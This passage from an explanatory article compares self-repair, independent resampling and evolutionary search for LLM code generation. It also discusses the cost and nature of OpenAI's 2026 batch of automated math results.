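*Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (2023) accounted for this extra compute on programming problems. Its system ran a program on unit tests, had one model explain the failure, and had another fix the program. With equal compute, generating new programs from scratch did as well as repair or better in several cases. Artificially improving the explanations made repairs much more effective, so diagnosing failures limited the system more than rewriting code did.

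*How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026) compared repair with independent sampling in four newer models on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems. Repair gave each model up to five attempts with error messages, and sampling gave it five independent attempts. Repair used 11% to 54% fewer tokens and solved at least as many problems with every model except the smallest, which had 8 billion parameters. Some of the difference may come from the sampling settings, because the repair runs always used the model's most likely output while the independent samples used a high level of randomness (a temperature of 0.8).

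With still smaller models, trying again blindly beat repair. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) tested versions of Qwen2.5-Coder with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on 378 short programming tasks. Whenever the first attempt failed, the system repeated the original instruction with one of four endings. One ending was blank, so the model just tried again. A placebo ending measured the effect of showing the model its own failed program, and another ending added the diagnosis. Each test compared the endings on the same failures, between 110 and 164 tasks, which makes this the fair comparison described above.

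One possible explanation for these results is that repair depends on understanding the error, which small models do badly. The kind of error also matters, because an undefined variable points to the line that needs fixing and a wrong answer doesn't. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* therefore suggests having weaker models repair the errors they can diagnose and start again when the program runs but gives a wrong answer.

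### One attempt against a full search

Salesforce also compared its search with a single request for faster code. The test covered seven frequently used functions from the company's main Java program, and the researchers measured speed by replaying real traffic. The table shows how many times faster each function became.

| Function | One call | Search | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| filterMap | 42.31 | 90.34 | Look items up in a hash set instead of scanning a list |
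| getInstanceIdMutations | 1.58 | 8.44 | Count the zeros first and avoid pattern matching |
| DomainSuffixPair.hashCode | 1.32 | 2.06 | Calculate the hash value directly |
| ApiName constructor | 0.85 | 1.85 | Find the separator instead of splitting the text |
| ComposedApiName.equals | 1.16 | 1.39 | First check whether both are the same object |
| serializeRowInfo | 1.26 | 1.21 | Replace plain text instead of patterns |
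| FieldIdentifier.hashCode | 1.38 | 1.27 | Avoid creating a temporary array |

The search produced faster code than a single call on five of the seven functions, with an average speedup of 15.22 against 7.12. Both averages are high mainly because of filterMap, and without it they fall to 2.70 and 1.26. The original filterMap code scanned one list for every item in another, which takes up to a million comparisons for two lists of 1,000 items. A hash set reduces this to about 2,000 steps.

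The single call did slightly better on the last two functions, where a well-known substitution gives nearly all the possible gain. *CodeEvolve* concludes that one call is enough for such cases and that search is worthwhile when the algorithm itself has to change.

The comparison has two weaknesses. The single calls used Claude 4 Sonnet, while the search results are averages over four other models. The single-call method also couldn't reject its own failures. Its version of the ApiName constructor was slower than the original, and keeping the original code in such cases would have raised the result from 0.85 to 1. The researchers didn't test a few repairs or the best of 20 samples, so the gap between one call and a full search doesn't show how much of the search was necessary.

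*ParEVO* (2026), which evolves parallel programs, measures more directly the gains that bounded refinement misses. Its baseline is the first program that passes all the tests, the point at which a repair loop would stop. After 30 iterations of evolution, the programs ran 2.2 times as fast as this baseline on average. That speedup could halve the computing bill for code that runs all day, though the extra iterations have no value to someone who needs only a correct answer.

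A better first prompt can sometimes replace part of a search. Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *From Heuristic Selection to Automated Algorithm Design*, measured which parts of a prompt most influenced the code a model wrote, and found that the example code and the instructions attached to it mattered most. They therefore gave the model strong published algorithms as examples and used the minimal loop.

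Huang and colleagues tested this on two standard collections of optimisation problems with three language models. Compared with six more elaborate methods, the simple loop had the best average rank in five of the six combinations of collection and model. With a fixed number of refinements, the quality of the result depends largely on the model's first draft, so good examples should help there as well, though the experiment tested only a search.

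### What stronger models can do with one prompt

A stronger model needs fewer repairs for the same task. If 95% of first attempts run instead of 60%, three repairs raise that share by about four percentage points instead of 35. People then give the model harder tasks, where first attempts fail again. The mathematics that OpenAI released on 6 October 2026 shows how hard these tasks have become.

OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 open problems, and it solved or made progress on 372. Most results came from a single prompt to a single agent, as Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), 63% of the 372 are complete solutions and another 27% settle special cases. A computer has checked complete Lean proofs for 42% of the 372. OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs by 10 October,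 and 14 others needed repairs.

However, an agent given a single prompt and a large enough budget can try many approaches and discard most of them within one conversation. Leech and colleagues estimate that each result took about three hours of computing and between 1 and 20 million tokens, far more tokens than Eureka's entire search used in Sun's tests. OpenAI published prompts and summaries of the model's attempts for only ten results, so outsiders can't tell how much of this work resembled a search.

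Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the computing cost at $100 to $1,000 per result. There were nearly 11 attempts for each of the 372 results, so if failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, the cost including failures was about $1,100 to $11,000 per result.

The release shows that automated discovery no longer needs a graded score. The FunSearch researchers had left out theorem proving because it lacked one. One of the new results is a 62-page proof that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. It is hard to see how a scoring function could grade half of that argument. The model had to evaluate its own partial progress, and a yes-or-no check at the end was enough. Only 78 of the 372 results (21%) are counterexamples, the kind of object that a search like FunSearch might also have found. Most of the others are general proofs.

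The release doesn't show that a single prompt can replace a search for heuristics, because OpenAI didn't compare the two. The tasks also differ, since how good a packing rule is depends on the items being packed, while a proof's correctness doesn't depend on data. A strong model could work out a suitable rule from measurements of the data, as AgenticEvolve's agent did, but someone still has to collect those measurements and test the rule by running it.

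A proof that an algorithm is faster may also have little to do with its speed in practice. One of the October results is a Fourier transform that takes on the order of n · (log n)^0.9999999999999 steps instead of n · log n. Even for 2⁶⁴ numbers, far more than any computer could store, the smaller exponent alone would save less than a billionth of the work. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, doesn't expect anyone to use the transform soon and knows of no direct practical use for any of the results, though he thinks their ideas could lead to practical uses later. Conversely, nobody could have proved in advance how much capacity AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule would save, because that depends on the jobs Google runs.
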